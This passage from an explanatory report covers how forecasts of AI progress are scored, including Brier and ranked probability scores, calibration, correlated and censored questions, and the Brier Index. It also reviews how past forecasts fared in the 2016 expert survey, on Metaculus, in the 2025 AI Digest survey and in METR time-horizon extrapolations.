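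The mean Brier score over successive deadlines is a ranked probability score (some people use the sum). It gives credit for being close. Forecaster C gives 30% to 2027 and 70% to the years after 2028. A also gave 30% to 2027 (60% minus 30%), so A and C get the same logarithmic score for that year, 1.20. But A put most of the remaining probability on the neighbouring years, so A's ranked probability score is better, at 0.097 compared with C's 0.33. This seems the better score for dates, because a patient or a clinic can plan better with a forecast that is off by one year than with one that is off by ten.

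If deadlines are daily instead of yearly, the calculation becomes the continuous ranked probability score, which can be expressed in years. If a forecaster names a single date with complete certainty, the score is the number of years between that date and the actual one.

### Calibration and resolving power

A calibration diagram shows whether events happen as often as a forecaster says they will. The analyst groups the forecasts by stated probability and plots one point per group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, every point is on the diagonal. If the events a forecaster called 80% likely happened 70% of the time, that point is below the diagonal.

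Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts. She gives 20% to 50 events, of which 15 happen, and 80% to another 50, of which 35 happen. Her points are at 30% and 70%, so her probabilities were too extreme in both directions, which is the usual meaning of overconfidence. Her mean Brier score is 0.22, and it splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolving power + base-rate uncertainty

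The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Both gaps are 10 points, so the error is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolving power measures how well she separated likely events from unlikely ones. Half of all the events happened, and each group's rate differs from that overall rate by 20 points, so her resolving power is 0.2² = 0.04. (Statisticians usually call this "resolution", which is easily confused with how a question resolves.) The base-rate uncertainty is the overall rate multiplied by one minus that rate, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The sum is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22.

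If she had said 50% every time, she would have been perfectly calibrated but scored worse, at 0.25, because she would have had no resolving power. If she had said 30% and 70% instead of 20% and 80%, she would have scored 0.21. Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor resolving power, since a forecaster who learns that she is overconfident can move her probabilities toward the middle. To improve her resolving power, she has to learn more about agents or clinics.

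The base-rate uncertainty depends on the questions, not on the forecaster. If only one event in ten happens, someone who always says 10% scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual cases. That score is much better than 0.22, but it doesn't make them the better forecaster. Similarly, a good score on dozens of questions that nearly everyone expects to resolve "no" is weak evidence of skill.

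The split is exact only if every forecast in a group states the same probability, so putting everything from 70% to 90% in one group leaves a remainder. Groups also have to be large enough, which is a serious problem for forecasts about AI agents.

### Too few independent events

If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 20 independent forecasts at 80%, the share that come true has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. It would be unremarkable for anywhere from 13 to 19 of the events to happen. An overconfident forecaster whose "80%" events happen 70% of the time would still see 16 or more of the 20 happen about 24% of the time, and so look well calibrated or even too cautious. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 180 forecasts at 80%.

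Those figures assume that the events are independent, but the events in AI forecasts often aren't. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (with the adapted harness) and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. Somebody who had forecast high scores on all three would have been right three times because of one release, and might have been wrong three times if OpenAI had postponed that release until after the deadline.

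The correction for calls to the same clinic also works here. If the outcomes of 20 forecasts at 80% have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they count as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about three independent forecasts. The standard error of the share of events that happen rises from 9 percentage points to 23, so even 12 of the 20 events happening would be only weak evidence that the forecaster was overconfident.

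The appointment test could easily create this problem. A contest might ask whether an agent will reach 90%, 95% and 99% by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029. That is nine questions, but one agent that reached 99% in 2027 would settle all of them. The analyst should count groups of related questions rather than single questions, and estimate the uncertainty from how much scores differ between groups. Better still, the contest could ask about unrelated events, such as whether an insurer will ban automated callers or how many hospitals will publish a booking channel for agents. Asking about several years also helps, although slow progress in one year can affect the next.

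### Forecasts that are still open

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 40% to each of 100 events happening by the end of 2030. By the end of 2028, 15 of them have happened. The other 85 forecasts are still open, because none can resolve "no" before the deadline. An analyst who checks only the resolved forecasts will find that all 15 events happened and conclude that the forecaster's probabilities were far too low. Statisticians call the open forecasts censored, because the analyst knows only that those events haven't happened yet.

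Counting the open forecasts as "no" is also wrong, because many of those events will still happen. The two mistakes favour different forecasters. The table compares the calibrated forecaster with one who gives each event a 10% chance, assuming that 40 of the events eventually happen.

| When and how the analyst scores | Says 40% | Says 10% |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2028, resolved forecasts only | 0.36 | 0.81 |
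| End of 2028, open forecasts counted as "no" | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| End of 2030, all forecasts | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Scoring only the resolved forecasts favours whoever gave the highest probabilities. Someone who said 99% every time would have a nearly perfect score in 2028 and a terrible one, 0.59, in 2030.

Questions with short deadlines cause a similar bias because they resolve first and may be easier or just different. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench's questions cover periods from a week to ten years, but most of those that had resolved were short-term. Early rankings were also unstable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median on a preliminary leaderboard, but three had fallen below it by mid-April. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it had a reason to stress this. By July, 17 entries ranked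 above the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

The simplest remedy is to also ask for probabilities at earlier deadlines, and to score each forecast only once its deadline has passed. A forecaster who gives 40% by the end of 2030 might also give 15% by the end of 2028. If 15 of 100 events given that 15% forecast have happened by the end of 2028, the 15% forecasts look well calibrated. This method needs no statistical assumptions, but it can't show whether the 40% was right.

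Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses more of the data. Suppose an analyst has 50 questions from two years ago and 50 from one year ago. In each group, five events happened in the first year, and nine more events in the older group happened in the second. The raw total of 19 out of 100 is too low as a two-year rate because half the questions have been open for only one year. The Kaplan–Meier method calculates each year's rate separately, using only the questions still open at the start of that year. In the first year, 10 of 100 events happened, so 90% of the questions remained open. In the second year, 9 of the remaining 45 older events happened, so 80% of those questions remained open. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 72% still open after two years, so the estimated two-year rate is 28%. If the forecasters' two-year probabilities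 averaged 28%, they were calibrated on average.

To get a Brier score from the same records, the analyst can count the 45 older questions that were still open after the first year twice, so that they also represent the 45 newer questions whose second year hasn't happened yet. That gives 10 + 2 × 9 = 28 events out of 100, the same rate as before. A forecaster who gave each event a 40% chance of happening within two years would score 0.28 × 0.36 + 0.72 × 0.16, or about 0.22.

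Both methods assume that the newer questions will behave in their second year as the older ones did, which is doubtful for AI. ARC Prize, for example, says its benchmarks must advance as AI does, so newer questions may well be about harder tests. Progress might also have sped up, which would make events happen sooner. Neither method can estimate anything beyond two years, because no question has been open longer. An analyst could go further by assuming a particular curve for the dates, but their evaluation would then depend on a forecast of their own.

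Voided questions raise the same problem. Leaving out the later years would do little harm if the university team stopped testing because its grant ran out for unrelated reasons. But if it stopped because agents were doing so badly that nobody wanted to pay for another test, most of the missing years would have been failures, and the estimated rate would be too high.

For a single open forecast, an analyst can use the logarithmic score year by year. No agent had met the threshold by the end of 2026. A had given this outcome 70% and B had given it 90%, so their scores so far were −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and −ln 0.9 = 0.11. For 2027, the analyst uses the probability each gave to that year if no agent met the threshold in 2026, which was 30/70, or 43%, for A and 20/90, or 22%, for B. An agent met the threshold in 2027, so A's score rose by 0.85 to 1.20 and B's by 1.50 to 1.61. A and B would have received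 the same totals if the analyst had scored them only at the end. This method requires forecasters to give a probability for every period and the analyst to choose when to check without regard to who is ahead.

### The Brier Index and a forecast to beat

Few readers would know whether a Brier score of 0.097 is good. Kučinskas and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute therefore proposed the Brier Index in 2026:

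Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

ForecastBench now reports its scores on this scale, where forecasting 50% every time gives an index of 50%. A's index is 69% and B's is 53%. The index isn't the percentage of correct answers. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, yet has an index of only 51%.

The index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues call it strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but a reader rightly questions this in a comment under their post. With a single question, the index is 100% minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which encourages people to exaggerate. Someone who believes the probability is 40% can expect an index of 52% by forecasting 40% and 60% by forecasting 0%. With many independent questions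 the problem nearly disappears, because the average Brier score is then fairly predictable and a forecaster lowers it by being honest. The problem remains if one model release settles all the questions together. A contest should therefore award prizes on the Brier score and use the index only to explain the results.

Changing the scale can also change an extrapolation. In March 2026, the institute used straight-line projections to estimate that language models would match superforecasters in March 2027 on the Brier score and in May 2027 on the index. The dates differ, even though the models' forecasts were the same, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

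Neither scale accounts for how hard the questions were, so a score needs to be compared with the score of another forecast on the same questions. Suppose a panel's median forecasts in the earlier example were 20%, 50% and 70%, which would give a mean Brier score of 0.127. A's score is 24% lower than the panel's, and B's is 74% higher. But B still beats someone who said 50% on every question and scored 0.25, so B seems to have some skill when compared with that weaker forecast.

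ForecastBench shows why the choice of comparison matters. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites, it gives entrants the current market price or crowd forecast. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying that figure would have earned a Brier Index of 70.93% on these questions in August 2026. The benchmark's own baseline models reached about 68% when they had the figure and 51.5% when they didn't. A score of 68% looks impressive compared with a coin flip, but it is lower than the models would have earned by copying the figure.

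A comparison also works best when everyone answers the same questions at the same time. The superforecasters on ForecastBench answered theirs in July 2024, while AI systems have answered different ones since. The institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's squared error on each question. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, the ranking by adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. But the institute adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions before publishing the index. As harder questions resolved, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3% to 75.6% between April and August 2026, although their forecasts and adjusted score hadn't changed.

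The appointment question has no market price to copy, so the organiser could record two comparison forecasts on the day it opens, one calculated from METR's trend and the other a panel's median forecast. A forecaster who beats the trend but not the panel has probably noticed something about clinics that the trend leaves out, but no more than the panel did. The date matters because later forecasts can use newer information. In Dominus's data, market prices had a Brier score of 0.084 when entrants saw them and 0.077 ten days later.

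## How past forecasts about AI have scored

Analysts have scored some sets of AI forecasts on their probabilities, by comparing how often events happened with how likely the forecasters said they were. They have scored others only on their medians, the forecasters' middle guesses, by checking how close these came to the outcomes. A forecast about the appointment test is a probability, so accurate medians are weaker evidence of its reliability than they may seem.

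### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a school history essay or handling telephone banking. Each researcher saw four of the tasks, picked at random. Some answered in the fixed-probabilities format, giving the years by which they thought AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do the task. Others answered in the fixed-years format, giving the chance by set years.

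Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, scored the first group's median answers. "Feasible" meant that a lab could achieve a milestone within a year if it tried. Outsiders can't see that, so he counted a milestone as feasible by February 2022, five and a half years after the survey, if an AI had publicly achieved it by February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 milestones, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

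This record does test probabilities, but coarsely. The survey gave only three points for each milestone, so Levermore mostly rounded down to the nearest one:

| Forecast after rounding | Milestones | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (25%) |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Rounding causes nearly half of the gap in the first row, which makes the researchers look more cautious than they were. For example, they gave telephone banking a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within six, so it counts as 10% here, but a straight line between the two points gives 43%. Straight lines between the survey's points would give the 24 milestones in that row an average chance of about 17%. Levermore thinks the rounding penalises the researchers unfairly, but it makes little difference to their Brier score, which is 0.22 when straight lines are used for all 32 milestones.

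Levermore also tested whether the researchers had the overall pace right. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast. Both scores are clearly worse than their actual 0.21, so they had the pace about right.

It is much less clear that the researchers knew which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.216, almost the same as the researchers. Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the milestones, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But this was only one shuffle, and it scored worse than average. The average over all possible shuffles of the rounded forecasts is 0.27, and about one in nine scores at least as well as the researchers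 did.

### Disputed rulings

Readers of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged several of Levermore's rulings, and he changed two. He had ruled that AI could beat the best players of the video game StarCraft 2, and reversed this after a reader pointed out that DeepMind's system beat 99.8% of players but not the champions. The researchers' score stayed the same because their forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. He also accepted that AI could explain a computer's moves in a game, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

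Four other disputes remained. One reader thought that AI could already translate as well as an untrained bilingual person and write a high-scoring history essay, but couldn't transcribe speech as well as people do. Levermore ruled the opposite way on all three. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts argued that language models hadn't met the milestone for writing a sorting program, because the question allowed the AI only a specification and some examples, but the models had seen finished sorting programs in training. Levermore replied that the limit applied to what the AI receives when it does the task.

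In the LessWrong discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a history teacher gave ChatGPT's essay on whaling 5 out of 9, which is a good pass but not a high grade. This was only one essay, and the result didn't settle whether AI could write a high-grade history essay.

All four disputed milestones had a rounded forecast of 10%, so reversing any one ruling moves the Brier score by 0.025:

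| Rulings | Researchers' score | Score for giving every milestone the share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Levermore's | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Transcription and sorting program not achieved | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Translation and essay also achieved | 0.26 | 0.23 |

The second and third rows each change two of Levermore's rulings. The researchers beat the uniform forecast in one row and lose to it in the other, so the evidence that they knew anything about individual milestones depends on a few debatable rulings.

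Another problem is that labs may not have tried some of the tasks. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best Angry Birds players within six years, but it didn't happen. Levermore thinks this is mostly because no lab made a serious attempt. If a lab could have done it, the forecast was right under the survey's definition but wrong under his. The appointment question avoids this problem because it requires an agent to actually pass a test, and it is void if nobody runs one.

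### Telephone banking

For telephone banking, the milestone closest to booking by phone, the median answers were 2019 for a 10% chance of AI achieving it, 2022 for a 50% chance and 2026 for a 90% chance. Levermore judged in 2023 that AI hadn't achieved it.

The researchers who gave probabilities for fixed dates were much more doubtful, with a median of 40% within ten years, compared with 90% for the other group. Those ten years ended in 2026. If the milestone is now feasible, the 90% forecast scores 0.01 and the 40% forecast scores 0.36. If it isn't, they score 0.81 and 0.16. The same community of experts can therefore score very differently depending on how the question is worded.

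The milestone probably still hasn't been met, though nobody seems to have tested it in the form the survey described. In the 2026 credit-card support test mentioned earlier, voice agents completed 63.1% of simulated calls. The test didn't compare them with human operators, and it couldn't show what a leading lab might achieve with a year's work.

The expected date for human-level telephone banking has also moved later. Researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a median of 2027, and the 2023 survey's combined forecast was about 2028. Each date was five or six years after the survey.

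### The same questions in 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander graded the 2016 survey separately and was impressed at first. He found that the median forecasts of its 352 respondents were too early for six milestones and too late for six. He then graded AI Impacts' summer 2022 repeat of the survey, which used the same wording with mostly different researchers, and judged its forecasts much worse.

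By the time Alexander graded the second survey, AI had achieved nine of the milestones, all earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Even if all 32 milestones had a 10% chance, only about three would be expected to happen that early. Some milestones had already been met when the researchers made their forecasts. For example, an AI had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 median forecast for poker was 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and, according to Alexander's judges, met five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

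The count of nine milestones early and none late makes the forecasts look worse than they were, because so soon after the survey a milestone could only have come early. The excess of surprises is harder to excuse, but the eight failures weren't all separate, because a forecaster who didn't foresee ChatGPT would have been wrong about five milestones at once.

Alexander suggests that researchers tend to say a task is a reasonable-sounding number of years away, whatever year they are asked. Someone who says "about six years" for every moderately hard task will look prescient if AI can do several of them six years later, as happened after 2016, and foolish if asked again just before then. The data partly support this. The second survey came six years after the first, and its median date for a milestone was three years later. The date would have been six years later if researchers had always given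 the same number of years, and unchanged if they had kept to the same dates.

The researchers surveyed in 2022 were also poor at predicting the order in which milestones would be reached. Alexander puts the correlation between the expected and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, which makes the good overall score from 2016 look more like luck. Anyone who relies on a survey for a date should check whether earlier rounds of the same survey put the event the same number of years away.

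### Questions on Metaculus

Metaculus analysed its users' record on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which 2,052 people had made 10,497 forecasts. The questions covered subjects such as AI companies' strategies, laws and export bans, as well as what AI can do. The users' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result away from 50%, scored 0.182.

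This record tests probabilities, and Metaculus published it partly to rebut a claim that its AI forecasts were near chance. That claim relied on a score of 0.237 from a subset of the questions. Metaculus also simulated how its users' forecasts would score if they were perfectly calibrated, and the simulated score was worse than the users' actual 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Metaculus therefore claims only that the data can't rule out perfect calibration. With only 64 questions, the data would also be consistent with moderate overconfidence.

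The 0.25 that Metaculus uses for comparison is easy to beat if most questions resolve the same way. If 30% of questions resolved "yes", someone who forecast 30% every time would score 0.21. The scores are also averages over the whole time a question was open, including the last days, when the answer may have been almost obvious. A forecast about the appointment test made two years ahead would probably score worse than the same person's average over those two years.

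On 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, the users did better. Their continuous ranked probability score was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range. The weighted forecast scored 0.103, slightly worse than the plain median. One of the analysts explained in a comment that the users had been overconfident on the questions where they did worst, and that moving their forecasts further toward the extremes had made the overconfidence worse.

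Alexander cites a separate comparison by Vasco Grilo, who measured how much Metaculus improved on a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened. The improvement was 0.88 on 56 AI questions and 1.25 on all 1,373 questions. AI may be harder to forecast than other subjects, or Metaculus may ask harder questions about it.

### Good medians and missed ranges

The AI Digest survey of 2025 has the most detailed record of forecasts about AI agents. Epoch AI reports that 421 people took part and that most of those who worked in AI had five years' experience or less. Participants made their forecasts around the start of the year for the end of it. They predicted a number for seven of the eleven questions, and some also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result.

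| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
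| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters mostly got the benchmarks right. Their medians on RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. But an accurate median doesn't show that forecasters know how uncertain to be. If everyone had given FrontierMath a range of 39.9% to 40.1%, the median would have been just as accurate, but every range would have excluded the actual score.

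The table shows a milder version of this. The median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than one percentage point, but nearly a quarter of the 80% ranges missed the actual score. The median for SWE-bench Verified was off by seven points, yet only 13% of the ranges missed. The FrontierMath median was accurate because it combined two groups whose errors roughly cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The median of those who answered before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high.

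Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of the ranges contained the outcome, which is encouragingly close to 80%. But there were only seven outcomes. All 111 ranges for AI revenue, for example, were scored against the same outcome, so they aren't 111 independent tests. Fewer than 40% of the people who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

Epoch AI also corrected the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The 86% in the table probably refers to the earlier figure. A major update to the benchmark in July altered most of the tasks, so the forecasters were predicting scores on a version of the test that didn't exist yet.

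Forecasters gave probabilities only for the four questions about OpenAI's risk levels. Three of the levels rose, and the median probabilities for those were 60%, 30% and 65%, giving a Brier score of 0.26. OpenAI removed the fourth category, so that question could not be scored. Three events are too few to show much about calibration, but there is no sign that the forecasters' skill with benchmarks carried over to these questions.

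### Benchmarks and the real world

The forecasters did worse on the two real-world measures. They predicted about half the actual revenue of AI companies and about three times the actual level of public concern. Because these errors were in opposite directions, a forecaster can't correct for them by moving every real-world forecast later.

Part of the revenue error came from the starting value of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total for OpenAI and Anthropic alone was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the newer figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low because revenue grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters do worse on real-world effects partly because they have less data to extrapolate from. Data on booking is also lacking, since nobody publishes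 a yearly figure for how many clinics hang up on automated callers.

Some forecasters also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these might attract regulators' attention, which was one reason the median forecast was 20 points too low. A forecaster could make a similar mistake about appointments by assuming that developers will hold back for fear of liability, or that clinics will block agents out of dislike.

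Eli Lifland reports that three members of the AI Futures Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 forecasters. They expect fast progress, but they didn't always choose the highest number. They did particularly well on public concern, which rose less than the median forecast, and on Cybench, where scores rose more. Two of them did worst on RE-Bench and one on SWE-bench Verified, in each case because their forecasts were too high. These results cover only the staff who agreed to be named, so the project's staff may have done worse on average.

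### Forecasts that follow a trend

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 survey, forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The longest horizon at the time was about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

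About six weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called her January forecast much too conservative and raised it to more than 100 hours. If her January uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, she had given a horizon of more than 100 hours about a 1% chance.

A change that large suggests the original range was too narrow. But the new number is only another forecast, and the 12-hour estimate behind it was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also relied on other evidence. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each, and agents had built large programs, such as a web browser, that would take people weeks or months.

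It may be impossible to say which forecast was better, because Cotra's figures of 24, 40 and 100 hours are all above the 16 hours that METR's older tasks can measure reliably. Longer tasks may make a measurement possible, but someone would then have to decide whether it measures what she forecast in January.

Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, tested the same kind of extrapolation on past models. They fitted a trend to the leading models released in 2023 and 2024 and compared it with eight leading models released later. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted. The median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted, a difference of about seven months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

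This check is weaker than a forecast published in 2024 would have been, because the researchers chose where to split the data after the results were known. The eight models also took the same tasks, and later models build on earlier ones, so they aren't eight independent tests of the trend. Malo and colleagues warn that the selection of models and changes in the tasks may also have affected the comparison. Their forecast, like Cotra's, concerns 50% success. The model with the longest horizon at that success rate in their data, 17.4 hours, had a horizon of only 3.1 hours at 80% success.

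### What carries over to booking

None of the forecasts described above were for when an agent would succeed at an everyday task at least 95% of the time. The telephone banking milestone is closest in subject, but its threshold was the performance of human operators. OSWorld's tasks are closest to booking on a website, but forecasters predicted the benchmark score at the end of one year, and the actual score was 72.6%.

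Forecasts that are fairly close when agents succeed 70% or 80% of the time may not be close at 95%. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected a success rate of 88%, and the best agent reached 80.9%. It therefore failed about 60% more often than expected (19% of the time instead of 12%). If the odds of success grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, as in the earlier example of yearly booking tests, an error of that size can shift a forecast date by about seven and a half months. The OSWorld error is about as large by the same measure, but there the agents did better than forecast.

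The SWE-bench Verified forecast may also have been impossible to meet honestly. Epoch AI doubted that flawed problems had held scores down, because other analyses had found that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, and models had between them solved 87%. OpenAI's audit, described earlier, suggests that more of the problems were flawed and that the highest score an agent could get honestly was perhaps 84%, four points below the median forecast. Before predicting a high score on any test, a forecaster should check whether a perfect agent could reach it.

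Whether past forecasts were too early or too late depends on the kind of task. Levermore found that by 2023 AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. Booking an appointment doesn't clearly belong to either group. Filling in a form is mostly text, while calling a busy receptionist is closer to telephone banking, where progress has been slow.

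These records can still help a forecaster decide how wide a range to give. The earlier example assumed a median wait of 20 months for booking on websites, with an 80% chance of a wait between 10 and 40. If progress runs ahead of the trend by as much as Malo and colleagues found, the wait falls to about 13 months. If booking turns out like telephone banking, which researchers expected in six years and which probably hasn't arrived after ten, the wait grows to at least 33 months. Both figures are inside the range, but neither is an extreme case. The 13 months is based on the median of eight models, and the 33 months is a minimum that rises every year telephone banking doesn't arrive. A forecaster who gave a range of only 15 to 25 months would have to explain why booking should be so much easier to predict than these two cases were.
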